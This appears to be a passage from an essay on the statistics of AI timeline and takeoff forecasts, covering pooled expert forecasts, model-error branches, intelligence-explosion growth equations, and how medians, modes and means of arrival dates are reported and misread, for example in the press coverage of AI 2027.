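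Few respondents are likely to have held exactly those beliefs, and a gamma curve is a much better fit for someone with one scenario and a long tail. The problem mostly affects dates outside the range of the answers. The survey's 10 percent date for high-level machine intelligence, 2027, was about four years away when people responded. Anyone who gave probabilities for periods of 10 years or more gave no direct estimate for 2027, so that date depends partly on the assumed shape of the curve. The median of 2047 is within the range of the questions and should be more robust.

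Some of the pooled distribution's width comes from how the question was worded. Grace and colleagues pooled respondents who gave years with those who gave probabilities, so the published median, about 24 years away, lies between the two groups' medians of 17 and 34 years. Future developments in AI won't settle that difference. Comparing people who answered the same form gives a better measure of how much researchers disagree.

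The published graph also shows a 95 percent confidence interval around the pooled curve. The interval describes how precisely the survey measured the average opinion, and it is much narrower than the range of dates the respondents thought possible. It was narrower in 2023 than in 2022, which Grace and colleagues attribute to more people taking part rather than to closer agreement among them.

### Ord's mixture of three experts

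A pool can also be useful with very few members. In the Forethought essay, for example, Toby Ord suggests mixing Kokotajlo's, Cotra's and Erdil's 2023 forecasts. The three curves overlap, so their mixture would be broad without the deep valley of the invented pair.

Ord argues that well-informed people from different fields, with different evidence and rules of thumb, have disagreed for years. A reader who adopts a narrow forecast has to assume that those who disagree are very unlikely to see things more clearly. Ord thinks this assumption is hard to justify, since between equally able people, the other person sees more clearly about half the time.

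The argument is weaker for a reader who has good reason to trust one expert more, though that reader can still use unequal weights. The width of the mixture also depends on which experts are chosen. Three people picked because they represent early, middle and late views will produce a wide mixture almost by design, and a different three might not. The experts' disagreement had also narrowed by the time of the essay, as Kokotajlo's forecast had moved later since 2023 and Erdil's had moved earlier, to a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work.

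Averaging forecasts cannot correct an error that all the forecasters share. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Any weighted average of these groups' central estimates would therefore also have been too slow. Most leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, so including their forecasts would have helped, even though they had an obvious interest in high expectations.

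### Three ways of dating the Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project has three methods of forecasting when the Automated Coder will arrive, based on coding uplift, company revenue and task length. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave the most weight to uplift. They had a fairly clear idea of how much AI would speed up coding at that milestone, but were unsure what task length it would correspond to, or whether any finite length would be enough. Task length, however, is easier to measure.

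For the revenue method, they related the leading AI company's annual revenue to a general index of AI capabilities. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which was rising by about 15 points a year. They expected growth to slow soon, so their median estimates of the current rate were only five- to sevenfold a year. They then guessed the leading company's revenue when the Automated Coder arrived. They considered revenue a less direct measure of coding ability because it also depends on profit margins and how much computing power a company uses to serve customers.

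The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. A linear pool alone would not make him more confident, because mixing three identical curves gives the same curve. As with the two clues, agreement justifies extra confidence only if the methods are independent. These methods are only partly independent, because the same authors chose the inputs for all three, and all three feed into the same larger model of AI progress. The authors tried not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. Lifland had already seen the results of the simple uplift model when he set his uplift inputs.

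Agreement between methods also did not produce agreement between authors. These are their final forecasts for the Automated Coder in August, on the assumption that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible:

| Author | 10 percent chance by | 50 percent chance by | 90 percent chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
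| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The medians are about two years apart, but the 90th-percentile dates are about 40 years apart. An equal-weight pool of the three forecasts would give roughly a two-thirds chance of arrival by January 2030. Much of the disagreement about the tail comes from how much each author distrusts the model.

### Doubt about the model as a branch

A forecaster can allow for the possibility that a model is wrong by adding another component to the mixture. The model's distribution gets most of the weight, and the rest goes to a wider distribution that applies if the model is wrong.

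Lifland's December 2025 forecast, with a median of mid-2032 and a 90th percentile of 2085, resembles this. According to the AI Futures Project, the model gave late 2030 and 2062 with his inputs, before he adjusted for unknown errors and a data bottleneck. His adjustments moved the median by about 18 months and the 90th percentile by 23 years. Delaying every date by 18 months would have moved the 90th percentile only to about 2064, so the change looks more like the effect of adding a small branch with much later dates. The data bottleneck fits that description well, since Lifland expected it to matter most if synthetic data, which AI systems generate themselves, proved hard to rely on.

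Halstead's August adjustment, from 70 to 60 percent for January 2030 and from nearly 90 to 80 percent for January 2035, makes a rough calculation possible. He did not describe this as adding a branch, but if he had, several combinations would give the same result:

| Weight on "the model is wrong" | Chance by January 2030 in that branch | Chance by January 2035 in that branch |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 0% | 20% |
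| 25% | 30% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 70% |

The published numbers could reflect either a small chance that the model is badly wrong or a large chance that it is slightly too fast. Readers can't tell which Halstead meant, and the difference matters when new evidence arrives. Forecasters who adjust a model by judgement should therefore state both the weight they give it and what they expect if the model is wrong.

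Both authors moved their dates later to allow for the unknown, as forecasters usually do. But by August 2026, Lifland's median had moved to January 2030, earlier than the model's date before he had adjusted it, although the model had also changed in the meantime. That autumn, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, and that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the fastest of their model-based forecasts, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

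The authors could not say with confidence why the model had been wrong. METR's estimate is also uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by any pace from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Even so, the episode is a good reason to include both early and late dates in a model-error branch. Doing so can widen the forecast on both sides while leaving the median almost unchanged.

The weight on model error should also depend on the milestone. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's findings concern the automation of AI research. They don't test the model's assumption that a superhuman AI researcher would soon lead to AI that matches top experts in every field. People who expect a long wait usually reject that assumption because they think that in other fields, AI will need data that is slow to collect. METR's findings could therefore justify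 more trust in the model's dates for automated AI research, but not in its dates for later milestones.

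## Fast and stalled branches in takeoff forecasts

Even with no war, depression or regulation, simulated takeoffs can fall into a fast group, lasting months, and a slow group, lasting many years. A feedback loop causes this split, because AI does the research that improves AI. If each doubling of AI capability takes less time than the last, takeoff accelerates, but if each takes longer, takeoff stalls until companies get more computing power.

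### The threshold between acceleration and stalling

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe the loop with a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much progress extra labour brings.

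1. Once AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Labour is then proportional to software quality, so E = kA.
2. Substituting this gives dA/dt = cA^(1+λ−β), where c = k^λ.
3. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, cA^(λ−β).
4. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long.

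Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, meaning r = λ/β is above 1. Chan and colleagues average estimates from three areas of AI research to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, AI companies would make a year's worth of progress at today's pace in about five weeks.

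The same arithmetic works for other values, with the first doubling still at 4.5 months and the supply of compute fixed:

| λ − β | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Nine doublings | Thirty doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 76% | 17 months | 19 months |
| 0.10 | 93% | 2.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 0 | 100% | 3.4 years | 11 years |
| −0.10 | 107% | 4.5 years | 37 years |
| −0.39 | 131% | 13 years | 4,000 years |

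The durations change gradually across the threshold. Over nine doublings, values just above or below it give takeoffs of a few years, filling the gap between the fast and slow groups. The groups separate clearly only if superintelligence is many doublings away or if the forecaster considers values near the threshold unlikely. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how best to measure A, so the number of doublings is also uncertain.

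Takeoffs just above the threshold also give the fast branch a long tail. In the equation, capability reaches infinity after 1/(εg) months, where ε is λ − β and g is the initial growth rate, about 0.154 a month for a 4.5-month doubling. In an invented example where ε is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.78, half of takeoffs reach that point within 17 months, but 14 percent take more than five years and 7 percent more than ten. Doubling the wait halves the chance of exceeding it, so the mean wait is infinite even though every takeoff accelerates. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result for a model in which improvements come in separate steps at random times.

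Chan and colleagues point out that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits, so a takeoff could start fast but stall before reaching superintelligence.

### Compute and the length of each round

The basic equation ignores the compute that researchers need for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the threshold for acceleration depends on how easily research labour can replace compute. If labour replaces compute easily, λ must still exceed β. In an intermediate case, labour and compute each contribute a fixed share to research, and labour's share of λ must exceed β. With the estimates above, progress would then accelerate only if compute's share were below about 28 percent. If labour is a poor substitute for compute, acceleration requires a negative β, meaning that ideas get easier to find, and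 even a fixed staff of human researchers would then produce an explosion.

Chan and colleagues think the evidence on compute is mixed. The limited data suggest that software alone can't cause an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. But researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and AI might improve the methods for doing this.

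A stalled takeoff still makes progress if compute keeps growing. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses a version of the equation in which research labour is compute multiplied by software efficiency. If compute grows at a steady rate g_C and λ is below β, the growth rate of software settles at λg_C/(β − λ). With invented values of λ = 0.8 and β = 1, software would double four times for every doubling of compute. The supply of chips therefore determines how quickly a stalled takeoff proceeds, so a blockade would delay it more than it would delay a fast takeoff.

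The time needed for each round of improvement limits how fast takeoff can be. Ord calls this the generation time and shows that capability can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If every round takes some minimum time, progress can still be faster than exponential, but only a finite number of rounds fit into any period. Large training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If superintelligence required four successive runs of that length, takeoff would last at least a year, whatever the value of r. Companies could avoid part of this delay by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project started explicitly simulating the training of the leading model, which lowered its estimate of the chance of a very fast takeoff.

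### How likely is each side?

The three estimates that Chan and colleagues average have wide 90 percent credible intervals for r: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last excludes values below 1. The probability of acceleration (r above 1) depends on the distribution fitted to each interval. For the widest, a normal distribution gives 78 percent and a lognormal only 51 percent. The estimates may also be biased. They come from years when compute was growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to research may be due to compute. But most of them leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which could make r too low.

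Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate how much AI progress would speed up. Their model can combine human and AI labour, with the AI share rising as AI becomes more efficient. They give about a 60 percent chance of fitting more than three years of progress at the recent pace into less than a year, and about a 20 percent chance of fitting in more than ten. That leaves about 40 percent each for three to ten years of progress and for less than three. Since the middle outcome is as likely as the slow one, these figures don't suggest separate groups of fast and slow outcomes.

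The AI Futures Model has a different threshold because it also represents "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments. It measures capability in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better software. Taste alone is enough for acceleration if each doubling of effective compute produces more than β doublings of taste. With Lifland's inputs, that was true in 38 percent of simulations. Many of the others still reached superintelligence quickly, so the 38 percent is not the weight of a "short takeoff" branch. The median simulation took about five years to go from the Automated Coder to superintelligence.

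### Reading Lifland's figures as a mixture

The AI Futures Project published the model's December 2025 takeoff results alongside Lifland's adjusted forecast, which gives these probabilities:

| Time from Automated Coder to superintelligence | Model | Lifland's adjusted forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| 1 to 3 years | 17% | 30% |
| More than 3 years | 57% | 40% |

Because the rows cover different lengths of time, the model's results can look like two groups with little between them even if the distribution has only one peak. The average density is 26 percent per year in the first year and 8.5 percent per year in the next two. A second peak would require the density to rise again later. The remaining 57 percent covers everything after three years, with no upper limit, so we can't tell from it whether that happens.

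Two different invented curves fit the model's figures. One is a single lognormal with a median of 4.5 years and a log-spread of 2.35. The other is a mixture, with 38 percent weight on a fast branch (median 0.7 years, log-spread 0.8) and 62 percent on a slow branch (median 14 years, log-spread 1.2). Both give a 26 percent chance of takeoff within one year, 43 percent within three and about 50 percent within five. On a logarithmic time axis, the single lognormal has one peak, while the mixture has two, with a dip near three years. On a linear time axis, the mixture's late peak becomes a shoulder, as in the main invented example. A reader would need the individual simulated durations to tell which curve fits the model better.

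Lifland's adjustment makes the two groups less distinct. It moves 17 points away from takeoffs of more than three years, with 13 going to takeoffs of one to three years and 4 to shorter ones. His main reasons for a similar adjustment in August 2026 were that AI would automate chip research, chip production and the wider economy, all of which could supply the compute that a stalled takeoff lacks. Factories take time to build, so it makes sense that many of the stalled cases would end up in the one-to-three-year range rather than below it.

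In the interview with Filan, Lifland put his median for the same period at two years and his 80th percentile at about ten, "or maybe a bit more". A lognormal that matches his adjusted 30 and 60 percent has a median of 2.1 years, but its 80th percentile is only about seven. A slow branch would produce the longer tail in his estimate, but one offhand percentile estimate is weak evidence for such a branch.

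Subtracting one median date from another doesn't give the median length of a takeoff. Lifland's median dates for the Automated Coder and for AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks were three years apart, but his median for the time between them was about 1.25 years. He explained that the wait for the first milestone and the wait from the first to the second both have long tails. The median of two such waits added together is usually longer than the sum of their medians, because a long delay in either one makes the total long.

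### Halstead's caps and floor

In the August 2026 update, Halstead adjusted the model's simulations directly. His forecast ends when AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which comes before superintelligence. He thought the model's long takeoffs were too long because it left out the automation of chip research and any unprecedented growth in chip production, so he gave each simulation a maximum length, drawn with equal probability from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. He also gave each simulation a 25 percent chance of a six-month minimum, to allow for unknown steps that can't be done in parallel.

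A simulated takeoff of 20 years has a one-in-four chance of staying at 20 years and the same chance of being capped at each of 10, 5 and 2 years, so its average length falls to 9.25 years. The caps never affect a takeoff of one month, but the floor raises it to six months a quarter of the time, so its average length rises to 2.25 months.

The caps multiply the chance that takeoff lasts longer than a given time by the share of caps above that time. The table applies them to an invented set of simulations:

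| Length of takeoff | Chance of lasting longer, before caps (invented) | Share of caps above this length | Chance of lasting longer, after caps | Probability moved to exactly this length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 65% | 3/4 | 49% | 16% |
| 5 years | 50% | 1/2 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 10 years | 40% | 1/4 | 10% | 10% |

If 15 percent of the original takeoffs were shorter than six months, the floor would move nearly 4 percent of all simulations to exactly six months. About 42 percent of simulations would then have one of four exact lengths. On a graph of durations, these lengths would appear as narrow spikes that a reader could mistake for separate scenarios, although they come only from Halstead's choice of round numbers.

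The caps can also determine the median. In this example it falls from five years to exactly two, because the chance of a takeoff shorter than two years is 35 percent and the spike at two years raises the cumulative chance to 51 percent. A cap of 2.5 years would probably have produced a median of exactly 2.5. The spikes largely disappear in a forecast of arrival dates, because the uncertain start date spreads each one over many years.

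Halstead wrote that allowing for hardware automation would make takeoffs of five years or more "quite unlikely". His caps halve the chance that takeoff lasts longer than five years, so whether such a takeoff becomes unlikely depends on how likely it was before the caps. A smoother method would be to model hardware automation as a second route to the milestone, with its own continuous distribution of finishing times, and end each simulation when either route reaches the milestone. The forecaster would still have to guess that distribution, but its shape would not depend on three round numbers.

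### How shocks and takeoff speed interact

The AI Futures Project now assumes in its takeoff figures, as in its dates, that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, so readers have to account for outside disruption separately. A short takeoff leaves less time for such disruption. At the 4.9 percent annual hazard that follows from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimates, the chance of disruption is about 5 percent over one year and 39 percent over ten.

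But a fast takeoff may itself provoke a shock. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, which gives its rivals a reason to threaten or attack it first. Governments might also impose emergency limits on AI research. For a one-year takeoff to carry the same total risk as a ten-year one, the annual hazard would have to be ten times as high. Such a large increase would not be absurd if the major powers believed the outcome would be permanent.

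Regulation may come too late to affect the fastest takeoffs. Chan and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion to outpace normal policymaking, so they want governments to prepare, for example by developing ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres. Governments that prepare could interrupt even a takeoff of a few months. Without this preparation, regulation will mostly lengthen takeoffs that were already slow, which would move the fast and slow groups further apart.

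In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander gives separate forecasts for several intervals that people often confuse. All of them start when AI can do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs.

| Gap ends when | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | Not given |
| AI is clearly smarter than top human geniuses in 90 percent of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
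| AI could advance technology by a century in one year, given laboratories and factories | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |

Alexander thinks that if AI takes more than ten years to spread through the economy (the first gap), regulation will almost certainly be the reason. He attributes slow progress in capability to compute shortages, limited training data and possible limits of current methods, not directly to regulation. Regulation could still delay the last milestone in the table indirectly, because inventors often can't develop the next generation of a technology until people have used the current one.

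These figures assume no nuclear war and no international pause. Alexander gives a 40 percent chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause before AI becomes impossible to stop, and thinks it could provide 20 to 50 more years. His 50 percent chance of reaching the last milestone within ten years would fall to 30 percent if pauses were equally likely at every takeoff speed, and if every pause happened during takeoff and lasted long enough to push the milestone past ten years. The reduction should be smaller, because some pauses would begin before takeoff and delay its start instead. Alexander also thinks pauses are more likely when timelines are long and there are more warnings. If pauses are also more likely in slow takeoffs, they would mostly affect cases that would have taken more than ten years anyway.

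### The pilot survey on acceleration

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters how likely a threefold acceleration was. Participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

| Median chance of threefold acceleration | Experts | Superforecasters |
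|---|---|---|
| With no extra assumption | 20% | 8% |
| If AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The extra assumption removed most of the disagreement between the groups, but only the superforecasters changed their forecasts. If a single person held the experts' median views, learning that AI could do month-long research projects would barely change that person's forecast of acceleration. But group medians don't have to be consistent in this way, because the median forecaster can be a different person for each question. The experts did respond to the stronger assumption that a panel agreed AI could replace human researchers. They then thought acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

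The 20 and 8 percent are not weights for a fast takeoff branch, because the question had a 2029 deadline and someone certain of a six-month takeoff in 2032 could have given a very low answer. The survey was also small, its experts were not a representative sample, and participants' answers to several questions differed by factors of hundreds or more. The survey preceded METR's autumn 2026 estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice the historical rate, which makes a threefold acceleration look more likely than it did then.

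The participants also estimated the chances of extreme social events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a halving or doubling of world energy use in one year. The experts' median was above 18 percent for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. Both groups raised their estimates considerably, and by similar proportions, when they assumed a threefold acceleration. They therefore agreed that rapid progress and upheaval tend to go together, which is a reason not to give fast and slow takeoffs the same annual risk of disruption. But a doubling of energy use could result from a successful takeoff, so a forecaster can't use these probabilities directly as the weight of a disruption branch. The superforecasters expected physical barriers and human intervention to prevent the extreme outcomes, and such intervention could also slow the takeoff.

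## Why medians, means and modes mislead, and what to report instead

After combining the branches, a forecaster has to report the result, and most people who hear it will remember one date. The main invented example, which has baseline, disruption and never branches, gives six candidates for that date.

| Summary (invented example) | Years from now | Chance of arrival by then |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | 3.9 | 20% |
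| Median of the baseline branch | 5.0 | 33% |
| Median, given that the milestone arrives | 6.4 | 45% |
| Median of the whole mixture | 7.2 | 50% |
| Mean, given that the milestone arrives | 10.1 | 61% |
| Mean of the whole mixture | Infinite | 90% |

All six are correct. Two forecasters with identical beliefs could seem to disagree by six years if one quoted the mode and the other quoted the mean given arrival. The mode is especially easy to misunderstand because arrival is more likely around year 3.9 than around any other time, yet there is a four-in-five chance that the milestone will not have arrived by then. The last row is infinite only because any chance that the milestone never arrives, however small, makes the mean infinite.

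### When the median moves too little or too much

Forecasters usually quote a median, but readers who follow only that number can miss large changes in a forecast. Suppose the forecaster in the example decides that a disruption would last much longer, and moves that branch's median from 20 years to 60. The overall median stays at about 7.2 years, because the disruption branch already had almost no probability before then. But the mean given arrival rises from 10.1 years to about 22, and the chance of arrival within 25 years falls from 83 to 65 percent, which would matter a great deal to a pension fund.

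The median can also jump when the forecast has hardly changed. In the version of the example where the disruption branch has a log-spread of 0.2, a valley separates two peaks. With weights of 0.55 for the baseline, 0.35 for disruption and 0.10 for never, the median is about 9.7 years. Moving 0.07 of the weight from the baseline to disruption raises the median to about 14.8 years, although the chance of arrival within ten years falls only from 50 to 44 percent.

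The size of the jump depends on the probability density around the median. If the cumulative chance near the median falls by a small amount Δ, the median moves later by roughly Δ/f, where f is the density there. In the valley, f is only one to two percent a year, so a fall of six or seven percentage points moves the median about five years later. If the baseline's weight starts at 0.65, the median is still on the slope of the first peak, and the same seven-point cut moves it by only 1.4 years.

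A flat curve has the same effect even without a valley. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) reconstructs Kokotajlo's forecasts back to 2018. That year he gave a 30 percent chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, and in early 2020 he gave 40 percent for a similar milestone. To plot these forecasts, the group guessed medians of roughly 2070 and 2050. A change of ten percentage points thus appears as a 20-year shift in the median, and the size of that shift depends on a part of the curve he had not described.

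### Which error each summary minimises

If a reader wants a single date, the best choice depends on how bad each possible error would be. The statistician Tilmann Gneiting argued in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2011) that anyone who asks for a single-number forecast should either state how they will score errors or name the summary they want. Otherwise, one forecaster may report a median and another a mean.

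| Cost of an error | Best date to name | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the square of its length | Mean | 10.1 years, given arrival |
| Proportional to its length | Median | 7.2 years |
| The same for every miss outside a very short window | Mode | 3.9 years |
| Four times as much per year if the milestone comes before the named date | 20th percentile | 3.9 years |

Moving the forecast date one day later adds a day of error in every future where the milestone has already arrived and removes a day in every future where it hasn't. The total error stops falling when these two groups are equally likely, which happens at the median. Futures in which the milestone never arrives are always in the second group, so a small chance of never makes the median later but not infinite.

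If the penalty for a wrong date is the square of the error, the best date to choose is the mean, where the probability-weighted distances to earlier and later dates are equal. An error of 20 years then counts as 400 times as bad as an error of one year. This makes sense for some engineering problems, but few people planning around AI would describe their losses that way.

The median is not the best date to prepare for when being late and being early are not equally bad. If each year of being caught unprepared is k times as bad as each year of preparing too early, the best date to be ready by is the one with a cumulative probability of 1/(1 + k). A regulator for whom k is 4 should be ready by the 20th percentile, in 3.9 years. (This matches the mode only by coincidence, because of the numbers invented for the example.) Using the same forecast, an organisation for which preparing early is three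 times as bad as being late should aim for the 75th percentile, at about 18.3 years.

The mode can also change with the length of the periods being compared, such as single years or four-year presidential terms. In the Kokotajlo forecast that Ord examines in Forethought's essay, the most likely single year is 2028, during the current US presidential term. But the most likely term is the next one, at 35 percent against 28 percent for the current term.

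### How newspapers compared unlike numbers

The press coverage of *AI 2027* shows how confusing these differences can be. When Kokotajlo began the first draft in January 2024, his median for AGI was 2027. It moved to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication, and Lifland's median at publication was 2031. The team considered setting the story a year later, but that would have taken a lot of work and changed few of its implications. They kept 2027, which was still at or near the most likely year for most of them.

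The story's dates therefore combine two kinds of summary. The takeoff year is roughly a mode, while *AI 2027* describes the pace of events during that year as "roughly our median guess". It says that the progression from AI that does most of a research engineer's job to AI that surpasses all humans at all tasks could plausibly go up to five times faster or slower, so a one-year takeoff could instead last five years.

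In December 2025, the AI Futures Project published its new model on a website that displayed another kind of date, the "arrival date with median parameters". This date comes from running the model once with every uncertain input set to its median. It can differ considerably from the median of many simulations with varying inputs. For example, if a milestone needs three independent advances, each with a median of five years, setting all three to their medians gives five years. But the chance that all three have arrived by then is one in eight, and if each wait is lognormal with a log-spread of 0.5, the true median is about 7.5 years.

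Branches can make the difference even larger. If a simulation in the main invented example first draws at random whether a disruption happens, with a 25 percent chance, the median setting for that input is "no". The median setting for "never arrives" is also "no", so a run with median parameters would give the baseline's five years, as if the other branches did not exist.

Such a run is still useful for seeing how much each input matters, because its date can be compared with dates from other runs of the same kind. In a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog in 2026, Lifland explained why his forecast for the Automated Coder was later than Kokotajlo's. With Kokotajlo's median parameters, the model gave June 2028. Changing the doubling time of AI's task length from 4 months to Lifland's 4.5 moved that to October 2028, and then adopting Lifland's view of the task length required moved it to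 December 2029.

Several newspapers instead compared the scenario's 2027 with the date on the new website. A report in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* began by announcing that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The news site TechCentral.ie reported that he and his colleagues now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s "rather than in 2027". In January 2026, the AI Futures Project published a correction that listed three kinds of error in other outlets' articles:

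| Outlet | Implied that the authors had been confident of 2027 | Compared the old mode with the new median-parameter date | Presented Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Guardian* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Daily Mirror* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *The Independent* | – | Yes | Yes |
| *The Washington Post* | – | Yes | Yes |
| *Inc* | Yes | – | – |

*The Washington Post* also compared the old mode with new medians that Kokotajlo had given in a tweet.

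The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later. Kokotajlo's median for AGI went from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, a delay of about two and a half years, and Lifland's went from 2031 to the start of 2035. But the early 2030s date they reported matched Lifland's median for the Automated Coder, which was early 2032, not Kokotajlo's, which was late 2029. Readers who took 2027 as Kokotajlo's old median and the early 2030s as his new one would have thought he had changed his mind much more than he had.

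The authors accept part of the blame. They call the comparison wrong but "tricky", because they had not reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently. In November 2025 they had added a note to the scenario explaining that 2027 was the modal year and that their medians were "somewhat longer", but its title still contained a single year. After the articles appeared, they changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings by default. One of them commented on *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that they had written to every publication's contact address. Only one replied, and it denied that anything was wrong with its article.

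The AI Futures Project reversed more than half of Kokotajlo's delay in April 2026, when it moved its medians for AI that matches top experts in virtually all fields about a year and a half earlier. Someone who had read only the January headlines would have thought his latest revision was toward later dates.

Some readers thought the mistake was choosing the mode at all. One of them asked on the Effective Altruism Forum why the team had not set the story in 2029 or 2030, between the two lead authors' medians, and warned that people would dismiss the whole project if 2027 passed without incident. One of the scenario's authors replied that the most likely year was a fair choice as long as it fell between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles and the team was open about it. The mode in the invented example, at the 20th percentile, would meet the percentile condition. Openness is harder to achieve,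 because newspapers can repeat a date without its explanation.

### Likeliest steps and the likeliest date

The word "mode" also confused people who knew the statistics. Lifland used it for the single most likely year for a superhuman coder to arrive, but some readers took it to mean the outcome of repeatedly choosing the most likely next event. A story written by choosing events that way can easily end before the most likely year.

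Suppose a milestone requires three consecutive steps, each of which most likely takes one year but averages two because it can overrun. Suppose also that the steps' lengths are independent and follow gamma distributions, like the curves fitted to the survey of AI researchers. A writer who assumes the most likely length for every step will forecast the milestone in year 3.

| Invented three-step project | Years |
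|---|---|
| Sum of the most likely step lengths | 3.0 |
| Most likely total | 5.0 |
| Median total | 5.7 |
| Mean total | 6.0 |

The project has only about an 8 percent chance of finishing within three years. The most likely total includes a typical amount of overrun, even though no particular step is likely to overrun.

A LessWrong commenter gave the analogy of an image in which each pixel independently has a 51 percent chance of being black. The single most likely image is entirely black, but nearly all images produced this way are about half white. To estimate how much white to expect, a forecaster should look at the distribution of the number of white pixels, not at the most likely image. Similarly, to forecast a date, they should look at the distribution of dates, not at the date in the most likely scenario.

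The *AI 2027* team did not follow the step-by-step rule strictly. They wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. Lifland wrote on LessWrong that they partly chose what felt most likely at each point and partly tried to keep the whole path plausible. For example, no particular breakthrough was likely in any particular month, but the team thought some breakthrough would probably come before the superhuman coder, so they included the ones they considered most likely. He told Filan that a vague story is more likely to be true, but that working through a detailed one is valuable even when it is unlikely. That is a good defence of writing scenarios, but it also means a reader should take the probability of a date from the forecast, not the story.

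### The missing fifth in an expert panel's median

A condition can mislead as much as the choice of summary. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives 2050 as the experts' median date for AGI in the heading of one of its findings. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance of AGI before 2100, and 2050 is the median date on the assumption that it does arrive before then. Removing the assumption means multiplying each cumulative chance by 0.8:

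| Year | Chance by then, given AGI before 2100 | Chance by then, without that assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The unconditional median is the date when the middle column reaches 50/80, or 62.5 percent. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so linear interpolation puts the median at about 2057. In the main invented example, allowing for no arrival moves the median by less than a year, from 6.4 to 7.2. The panel's median moves further because the panel gives twice as much weight to no arrival and its curve rises by only about 1.3 points a year around 2050, so gaining the ten points needed to reach 50 percent takes more than seven years.

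The superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance, with a conditional median of 2047, so their unconditional median must be later than 2047. The published summary omits the quartiles needed to work out how much later.

The figure of 2057 is only approximate, because 80 percent and 2050 are group medians, which can come from different people. For example, three panellists might give AGI before 2100 probabilities of 80, 60 and 95 percent. If it does arrive by then, they give it a 70, 50 and 30 percent chance of coming by 2050. The two medians, 80 and 50 percent, multiply to 40 percent, but the panellists' own chances of AGI by 2050 are 56, 30 and 28.5 percent, with a median of 30. The institute could avoid this problem by calculating each person's unconditional dates before taking the median.

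Another problem is that panellists estimated when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be years after a system first qualifies. To qualify, a commercial system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The remaining 20 percent therefore covers AGI after 2100, no AGI at all, and AGI that most of the panel doesn't recognise, so it can't be used directly as the weight of a scenario in which AGI never arrives.

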